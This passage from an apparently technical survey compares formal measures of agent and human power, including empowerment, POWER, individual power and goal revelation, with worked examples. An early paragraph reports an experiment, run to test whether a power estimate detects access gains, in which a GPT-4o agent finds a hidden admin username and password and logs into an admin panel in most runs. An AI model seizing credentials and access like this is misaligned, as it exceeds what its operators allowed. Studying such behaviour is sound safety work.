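τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, shows the same weakness. In its airline domain, three versions of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 in order of size, which matched the order of their rewards. Three models fall into the right order by chance one time in six, so this is slight evidence. In the retail domain, where the models passed only 3 to 7% of tasks, the order reversed. The smaller models invented a variety of invalid commands, and the resulting variety of error messages counted as influence.

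Song and colleagues also tested whether the estimate could detect when an agent gains new access. They changed a shopping website so that the agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could use the administrator's panel. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in during 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.154 bits for typing a valid password and −0.112 bits for typing an invalid one, although neither action earned any reward. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the estimates contain errors of at least 0.112 bits, and the difference between the two averages is more informative than either one alone. That difference was 0.266 bits for passwords. For usernames it was 0.204 bits and not statistically significant, possibly because a username is of little use without its password.

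## Individual power, and how it compares with empowerment

A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to get anything they want, because empowerment counts distinguishable results whether or not anyone cares about them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting attainable goals instead. They want AI systems to protect people's power without having to learn what each person wants, so their measure, individual power, covers a wide range of goals a person might have.

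### Goals, capabilities and the score

A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the kitchen. To score the person's present state s, one asks of each goal g in the family how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it. Answering this takes a goal-conditioned policy, which receives a goal as an input and acts accordingly. It is a model of how the person would really behave, so it can include habits and mistakes. The answer is the person's capability for g:

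- C(s, g) = 1 if s already belongs to g
- C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended outside g
- C(s, g) = γ · E[C(next state, g)] otherwise

The capability is therefore a discounted probability of attaining the goal. With γ = 0.9, a person who is certain to reach the kitchen in two steps has a capability of 0.81 for that goal. Individual power adds up powers of the capabilities and takes the logarithm:

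I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over the family of goals, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Ignoring discounting, as the examples below do, someone who can attain any one of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), described the measure as counting the effective number of goals a person can achieve.

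### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I from seven axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutrality | Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to | |
| Monotonicity | The score rises continuously with each capability | |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two states does not affect their order | |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with capability 0 changes nothing | With the three above: a sum of f(C) over goals |
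| Reliability | Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score | f curves upwards |
| Delay | Discounting all capabilities by the same factor leaves the order of states unchanged | f(C) is proportional to C^ζ, with ζ > 1 |
| Composition | Scores add when two situations do not interact | The logarithm |

To illustrate the composition axiom, suppose a person can choose one of four rooms and, separately, one of two meals. There are eight combined goals, and log₂ 8 = 3 bits is the sum of 2 bits for the rooms and 1 bit for the meals.

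Six further axioms concern the capability itself. It must depend only on the probabilities of the possible courses of events, be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and be 1 only once the person has attained the goal. It must also follow step by step from the capabilities in the possible next states and rise continuously with them. If two situations share a next state with equal probability, that state must not affect which situation has the higher capability. Other formulas also satisfy these axioms, such as γ · √E[C²], which would assign a capability of about 0.71γ instead of 0.5γ to a fifty-fifty chance of attaining a goal at the next step. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest.

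The exponent ζ sets how much reliability counts relative to the number of attainable goals. Suppose a person could attain any of four goals with probability 0.6 in one state, and either of two goals with certainty in another. With ζ = 1 the sums are 2.4 and 2, so the state with four goals ranks higher. With ζ = 2 they are 1.44 and 2, so it ranks lower. The ranking changes at about ζ = 1.36, and the axioms allow values above and below that.

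Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 for its symmetry. Suppose a lamp can be red or green, and each colour is a goal. A person who can choose the colour has 1 bit of power. If the lamp is always red, the sum is 1 + 0 and the power is 0 bits. If the colour is random, the sum is 2 · (1/2)^ζ, which gives −1 bit when ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham treat the random lamp as a case where chance has all the power, so they want its score to be as far below zero as the score for full control is above it. This argument appeals to neatness, and someone who cared more about variety would have no reason to accept it.

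### The goal family as a prior

Neutrality amounts to a uniform prior over the goals in the family, so the weights depend only on which goals are listed. With N goals, the sum is N times the unweighted average of C^ζ, so individual power has the same general form as the other goal-averaged scores, except that it takes the logarithm of the sum.

Suppose the goals are to end up in the bedroom, the kitchen or the vault. A person in the bedroom can attain two of them and has 1 bit of individual power. A person in the passage to the vault can attain only one and has 0 bits. If three corners of the vault are listed as separate goals, the passage gets log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and overtakes the bedroom, as it did under POWER and empowerment. Broad goals also distort the score. Adding "end up indoors" to the original list adds 1 to both sums, so the gap between the bedroom and the passage shrinks from 1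 bit to 0.58.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that goals can come in many variations or be too broad, and that someone could manipulate the list. One remedy they consider is to make every state of the model a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But this credits people for things that would happen to them anyway. Under their formula, a corridor with three forced steps ahead scores almost 2 bits when γ is close to 1, while a choice between two final rooms scores about 1.6. The result also depends on how finely the model divides the world into states, and Heitzig and Potham warn that this level of detail and the choice of goals could lead to "wishful thinking". They also suggest that a system that learns about people's real goals could replace the plain sum with an average under a changing prior, which would make the weights explicit.

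### Capable people and confused ones

Empowerment depends on the best possible way of using one's actions, and POWER on the best possible policy for each goal. Individual power depends on what the person would probably do. Heitzig and Potham illustrate the difference with a menu of k options, each of which attains a different goal. The person chooses with Boltzmann probabilities, so they sometimes pick a wrong option. If the right option is e³ (about 20) times as likely as each wrong one, individual power with ζ = 2 peaks at 2.4 bits with about 19 options. With 100 options it falls to 1.5 bits, because the person picks the right one only 17% of the time. Empowerment keeps rising with the number of options, reaching 6.64 bits at 100.

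For a single choice, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment if each outcome is a goal, ζ = 1 and the person is fully rational. For example, if each of two buttons lights its own lamp 90% of the time and the other lamp 10% of the time, individual power is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.53 bits. The inequality can fail if any of the conditions is dropped. A person who presses a button at random has 0 bits of individual power, while empowerment is still 0.53 bits. If ζ = 2 and the buttons light a lamp at random, individual power is −1 bit and empowerment is 0.

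### From attainment to empowerment in three steps

Heitzig and two other colleagues have since connected the two measures. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, place a third quantity between them, goal revelation. Imagine an observer who does not know which of N goals a person is pursuing, considers them equally likely, and watches which states follow. Goal revelation is the number of bits the observer learns about the goal on average, so it can be at most log₂ N. For any state, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

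floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

The floor rests on a simple way of guessing. The observer waits to see which goal the person attains and names that one. This works only if no course of events attains two goals, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first goal that comes about, and they require that the person has attained none at the start. The guess is then right with probability at least 2^I/N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain a successful guesser can still be. If the guess is wrong with probability e, the remaining uncertainty is at most

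h(e) + e · log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. With two goals and a capability of 0.9 for each, e is 0.1 and at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the observer learns at least 0.53 of a possible 1 bit. The floor is 0 when the guaranteed success rate is no better than chance. It rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when the person can attain every goal with certainty.

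Realised influence is the information that flows from the person's actions into the states that follow. It cannot be smaller than goal revelation because the goal affects the world only through those actions. The proof needs directed information, which accounts for the order of events, because people also react to what they see. Suppose the states are pure noise and the person's only action is to report whether the first state matches their goal. The states alone reveal nothing about the goal, but the states and the report together do. If we ignored the order, we could mistake this relationship for influence. Realised influence exceeds goal revelation when the person acts partly at random, because an action can change the world without revealing anything about the goal. The two are equal when the goal and the states so far determine every action.

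Empowerment is the largest influence a person could have by any way of acting, so it is at least as large as the influence of their actual behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the version of empowerment in which the person can react along the way and the whole path of states counts. This version gives the highest value of the usual ones, so it is the safest upper bound.

Goals can stay hidden because different goals lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours lead to the same states. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal, however well the person acts.

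### A board of switches and a pair of swapped buttons

None of these inequalities holds in reverse, so a high score for one quantity does not guarantee high scores for the quantities to its left. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with two small examples.

In one example, a person stands in a hub with four rooms and a board of seven switches. Each goal is to enter one of the rooms. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. A robot decides whether to enable the switches and keep the doors shut, or enable the doors and freeze the switches.

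| | Switches work | Doors work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different courses of events | 8³ = 512 | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Capability for each goal | 0 | 1 |

With working switches, each step has eight distinguishable results, one for each switch and one for no change. With working doors, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore keep the doors shut. Adding switches or steps widens the gap in empowerment without limit.

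The board is worthless only because nobody in the example wants to flip a switch. If the family also contained seven goals of the form "flip switch 1 before anything else happens", individual power would be log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits with working switches and 2 bits with working doors, so it would favour the board, as empowerment does. The example shows that empowerment can fail people whose goals are known to be few and specific, but it doesn't show how to list the goals when we don't know this.

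The other example has two goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90% of the time. Its failures look the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal when the interface works and nothing when it fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the connections are swapped so that pursuing either goal brings about the other, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, because each outcome identifies the goal as reliably as before, but the person never attains what they want. Individual power falls without limit, and its floor drops from 0.53 bits to 0. Empowerment doesn't change with the swap either, just as it is still a full bit when the lamps always light the wrong colour.

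A real person would soon notice the swap and press the other button, but the example holds the person's policy fixed. Whether individual power detects a confusing interface therefore depends on how accurately the goal-conditioned policy models the way people learn.

### How often the measures agree in random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the quantities in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state the person chooses one of eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome is a goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve the current one. They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure agreement, which is the share of pairs of states that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

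| | Rank correlation | Same best state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% of environments |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 41.8% of environments |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | not reported |

The floor rises with individual power, so both rank these states in the same order. A correlation of 0.58 means that empowerment and individual power order about 79% of pairs the same way. Two scores that picked the best of 50 states at random would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement on the best state when they liken it to a coin flip. The disagreements are also mostly mild, since the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

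They caution that the setting favours agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless switches, and every action has its normal effect, so nothing is swapped. Adding useless switches or swapped effects could remove the agreement entirely. Agreement was also lower in larger environments. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulation sets ζ = 1, which the reliability axiom excludes, so it does not show how often the measures would agree under Heitzig and Potham's preferred exponent.

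Calculating the floor requires people's capabilities for goals they may never pursue, which logs of real behaviour don't contain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore prove another floor that uses only how often people attain the goal they pursue and how many goals a typical course of events satisfies. If people succeed 80% of the time and a typical course of events satisfies two of ten goals, an observer learns at least 1.2 bits. The researchers suggest tracking this figure to see whether the users of a deployed system are losing power, but they advise against training the system on it because that would corrupt the measurement.

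### What skills learned without rewards are good for

An agent can also maximise this kind of information about itself. In information-based skill learning, it learns a set of policies, called skills, that lead to states different enough for an observer to tell which skill it is using. The agent learns without rewards, in the hope that the skills will help with whatever reward function comes later. The quantity resembles goal revelation, except that the agent makes up the labels, so it doesn't matter which skill gets which label.

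*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows what this guarantees when rewards depend only on the state. Each skill is optimal for some reward function, but the skills do not, in general, cover every optimal behaviour. They all lie at the same information distance from their average. There are at most as many distinct skills as states, except in special cases where more optimal behaviours than states lie at that distance. The number of different optimal behaviours, however, can be as large as the number of actions raised to the number of states. With ten states and four actions, that is at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 optimal behaviours. An agent that only picks the best of its skills will therefore perform suboptimally on many reward functions.

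The average of the skills has a stronger guarantee. Suppose an agent can settle in one of three rooms and has to start from some mixture of them before it learns which one is rewarded. The information distance between the mixture and the rewarded room measures how much it must then adapt. With three skills, one per room, the average mixture is one third each, and the distance is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits whichever room is rewarded. A mixture of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has a distance of 2 bits in the worst case. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average is always the best starting point in this sense for the worst-case reward function. The result needs no prior over goals, because it considers only the worst case. It assumes that the agent can directly change the share of time it spends in each state, which Eysenbach and colleagues call somewhat unrealistic.

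A guarantee about typical reward functions again requires a prior over them. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a lower limit on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a random reward function, provided that the distribution of reward functions is isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction. If the distribution does favour some directions, an empowered state may allow no adaptation at all, as happens with the board of switches when only the rooms carry rewards. The paper also shows that, with continuous states, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still allow arbitrarily little adaptation.

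## Scoring an agent and scoring its situation

A surgeon in a prison cell is as skilled as she was in the operating theatre, but she can achieve much less. Whether imprisonment lowers her score depends on the measure. In a Markov decision process, value depends on the policy, the starting state and the reward function. A goal-averaged score averages over reward functions, but the measure must still specify how to treat the policy and the starting state.

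Universal intelligence starts every agent at the beginning of the same environments and compares their policies, so being in the cell doesn't change an agent's score. POWER compares states and assumes the best policy for each reward function. The state of a cat asleep in the bedroom therefore has a POWER of 2/3, even though the cat will never use the kitchen door. Empowerment also compares states, and assumes that the agent uses its actions in the most informative way. Individual power depends on both a person's state and a model of how that person behaves.

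### Averaging before or after choosing the policy

Universal intelligence and POWER also apply the average and the maximum in opposite orders. Suppose each goal g has weight w(g), and V(π, g) is the value of policy π on that goal. Then

max over π of Σ w(g) · V(π, g) ≤ Σ w(g) · max over π of V(π, g)

The left side uses one policy for all the goals, while the right side uses the best policy for each goal. No single policy can achieve more value on a goal than that goal's best policy, so its average value cannot exceed the average of the best values. The two sides are equal only if some policy is optimal for every goal with positive weight.

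AIXI is the best single policy for the universal mixture. Leike and Hutter define the optimal value separately for each environment, and the average of those values is an upper bound that AIXI generally cannot reach. On the button machine with equal weights and γ = 0.9, the best single policy is the learner that switches after a failure, which scores 0.725. An agent that knew the rewards in advance would average 0.75. The difference of 0.025 comes from the press that the learner wastes when only b gives reward. The gap can be much larger when the first action leads to permanent reward or permanent punishment. If two equally likely versions of the environment differ in which action is the good one, every policy averages 0.5, while an agent that knew the version in advance would average 1. Decision theorists call this gap the expected value of perfect information.

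POWER scores the agent's situation. It assumes an ideal agent that knows the reward function and the transition probabilities from the start, while an agent scored by universal intelligence has to learn both.

### What skill and options each contribute

An agent must enter one of several rooms and stay there. Each room's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The table gives the average reward per step, counted from the next step onwards as in POWER. In the first column, the agent is in a terminal state, so it has no choice to make.

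| Agent | Terminal state | Two final rooms | Nine final rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the rewards and picks the best room | 1/2 | 2/3 | 9/10 |
| Does not know the rewards | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows the rewards and picks the worst room | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/10 |

The top row is POWER. With two rooms, an informed agent scores 1/6 more than a goal-blind one, and also 1/6 more than an informed agent in the terminal state. This is a single gain from having skill and options together, since neither adds anything without the other. Crediting 1/6 to each would count it twice. Extra rooms lower the score of the agent in the bottom row because they give it more ways to find a bad room.

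The goal-blind agent gets 1/2 everywhere only because every room has the same average reward. Suppose the second room's reward is uniform between 0.5 and 1 instead. An agent that knows this distribution, but not the actual rewards, enters the second room and averages 0.75. A fully informed agent averages about 0.79, so an agent that knows only the prior gets most of the benefit of having a choice.

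### Agents between the extremes

Real agents fall somewhere between the top two rows. Turner and colleagues model them with a function that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would actually follow, which is informally the best policy it knows about. Replacing the optimal policy with this one in the definition of POWER extends it to suboptimal agents. Ordinary POWER is the special case in which the function always returns an optimal policy.

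Their example is an environment where the number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Half lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find the first, second and fifth states but has practically no chance of finding the other two. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the scores are as follows.

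| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left | On the right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Everything | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.75 |

Ordinary POWER ranks the right above the left, but the left is better for the agent in the middle row, because on the right it can reach only one final state on purpose. A ranking of states by POWER can therefore be wrong for a particular agent, even if everyone agrees on the distribution of goals. Such an agent can increase its score by moving to a better state or by learning more about its current one.

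Like individual power, this score depends on how the agent would pursue goals it may never have. This is easier to test in a goal-conditioned program than in a person, because an examiner can give the program one goal after another and observe what it does.

### Training on an average over future goals

Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to build agents of this kind. The agent explores or studies its environment without any rewards, then receives a description of a reward function and must act well with no further learning. Researchers usually test such agents by their average performance over a set of reward functions, so the test score is a goal-averaged score for the agent in that environment. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, points out that most methods do not train for this average because nobody knows the distribution of future tasks. He shows that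 one can train for it directly under several priors that assume little about the tasks.

With unlimited computation, the agent could store the optimal policy for every possible reward function. A practical agent compresses the reward function into a short list of numbers, and reward functions with the same list get the same policy. Ollivier proves that the best policy for such a group is the optimal policy for its average reward function. This is because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the group equals its value under the average reward function.

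The result connects the two sides of the inequality. If the summary preserves the whole reward function, the agent achieves the average of the best values, and if the summary is always the same, the agent must use one policy for every reward function. Between these extremes, the average depends on which information the summary preserves. In the earlier example of the two final rooms, a one-bit summary could record whether the first room's reward exceeds 1/2. The agent would then enter the first room when it does and the second when it does not, averaging 0.625. If the bit instead records which room is better, the agent averages 2/3, as much as if it knew both rewards.

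The best summary of the rewards depends on the prior. Suppose an agent can go directly to any of 100 places and stay there, and the summary is a single number computed linearly from the rewards. If the rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Ollivier's analysis implies that the best summary compares the rewards at two places, and the agent goes to the better one. It earns about 0.56 per step on average, compared with 0 for an agent that doesn't know the goal and about 2.5 for one that knows it fully. If instead only one place, chosen at random, gives a reward, comparing two places finds it in 2 cases out of 100. A summary that assigns each place its own number finds it every time, but is of little use for other kinds of reward. Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of priors, though he is unsure how much this would help.

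A method can have a prior over goals even if its definition leaves them out. VISR, a form of the information-based skill learning that Eysenbach and colleagues analysed, labels each skill with a hidden code, and its definition does not mention performance on later tasks. Ollivier shows that its algorithm nevertheless comes close to maximising average performance when every state's reward is independent noise. The only difference is in how VISR scales the code and the features matched with it.

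The forward-backward method, which Touati and Ollivier developed earlier, does not train on an explicit distribution of tasks. It learns a compact representation of where many different policies would take the agent in the long run. Ollivier describes this as an implicit prior closer in spirit to a model of the world, and says there is no reason for the method to be optimal if the task distribution is known.

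### What competence over many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. Their environments are Markov decision processes with finitely many states and no rewards. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, so it can't get trapped. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, for example, it must succeed at least 40% of the time where the best policy would succeed 80% of the time.

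Richens and colleagues prove that, for n greater than 1, the agent's policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for sequences of 101 sub-goals and 0.01 for sequences of 10,001. Even an agent that fails often must have accurate information about its environment if it can handle long enough sequences. The bound is weaker in relative terms for rare events. With P = 0.001, δ = 0.5 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.006, six times the probability itself.

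The proof works by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a gate, and the agent will pull it 100 times. One goal is that the gate opens at most k times, and the other is that it opens more than k times. The agent commits to one of them with its first action. If a good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 29 and "at most k" when k is 30, the examiner can infer, without pulling the lever, that it works about 30% of the time.

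The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal that depends only on the next step while its policy reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is more likely to achieve the goal, not how likely.

The theorem requires a bounded failure rate on each goal that its proof uses, and a high average score does not ensure this. An agent whose failure rate averages 0.04 over 100 equally weighted goals may fail completely on four of them. Richens and colleagues tested this case in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly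 in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer sequences. This is encouraging evidence that average competence may be enough, but it comes from only one small type of environment.

The theorem is also about information that someone could extract from the policy, and it doesn't establish that the agent plans with a model or believes anything. Competence over many goals in one environment is different from competence in many environments, which universal intelligence averages over. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to changes in an environment requires more causal knowledge. Suppose two lamps always light together because one switches the other on. An agent can achieve every goal involving the lamps without knowing which one controls the other, but it needs to know which one does once somebody cuts the wire between them.

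### Able agents that pursue something else

An agent's score also depends on whether it pursues the goals the examiner sets. The ideal agent in POWER always does. A real agent may pursue other goals, so a low score could result from either that or a lack of ability.

An agent that minimises reward has to learn as much about its environment as one that maximises it, and a programmer can turn one into the other by reversing the sign of the reward. Yet the minimiser gets the lowest possible score. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, make this relationship precise. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and define an agent's dual as the agent that acts as the original would if every reward had the opposite sign. An environment's dual is the same environment with its rewards reversed. The dual agent in the dual environment then earns the negative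 of what the original agent earns in the original environment.

This carries over to the universal score only if each environment has the same complexity as its dual. Alexander and Hutter show how to ensure this on any suitable reference machine by starting every program with a keyword that determines whether the rewards are reversed, as the first bit does in the AIQ test. On such a machine, the dual of an agent with universal intelligence Υ(π) scores −Υ(π).

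An agent whose actions do not depend on its rewards is its own dual, so it scores exactly 0. This applies to a program that presses one button forever, and also to one that ignores rewards and skilfully makes as many paperclips as it can in every environment. The version of POWER for suboptimal agents has the same problem. An agent with a fixed goal of its own follows the same policy whatever reward function the examiner supplies. With independent, identically distributed rewards, its score in every state is therefore the average reward, the same as for an agent that acts at random.

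Alexander and Hutter offer their symmetry as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question about what makes a reference machine desirable. It removes one arbitrary element, since no agent can score well just because the environments reward everyone, but an examiner can still rig the ranking. Suppose almost all the weight is on one environment and its dual. The environment first gives a reward of 0.01, then a total of 0.9 for choosing α or −0.9 for choosing β. The dual reverses all the signs. An agent that chooses α after a positive reward and β after a negative one averages 0.9. If the examiner swaps α and β in the definition, the same agent averages −0.9, and the machine is still symmetric.

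One could also take the absolute value of the score. Alexander and Hutter compare a reward minimiser to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test. On a 20-question test, a guesser is as unlikely to get every question wrong as to get every question right, with less than one chance in a million of each. The minimiser's absolute score is therefore as high as the maximiser's. They regard the two scores as equally valid, because the signed score measures performance and the absolute score measures how consistently an agent pushes rewards to an extreme in either direction.

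Taking the absolute value leaves the paperclip maker's score at 0. It also gives 0 to an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each environment to decide whether to maximise or minimise, although this agent is highly skilled in every run.

To give the paperclip maker credit, an examiner would have to know that its goal is paperclips and score it on them. Inferring the goal from behaviour alone is too easy, because one can usually find a reward function that fits the behaviour afterwards, as Turner accepted for trained agents. Even a stone scores perfectly under a reward function that rewards it for doing exactly what it does. Richens and colleagues make the related point that theorems deriving an agent's beliefs and goals from its choices may assign both to a policy that acts purely at random.
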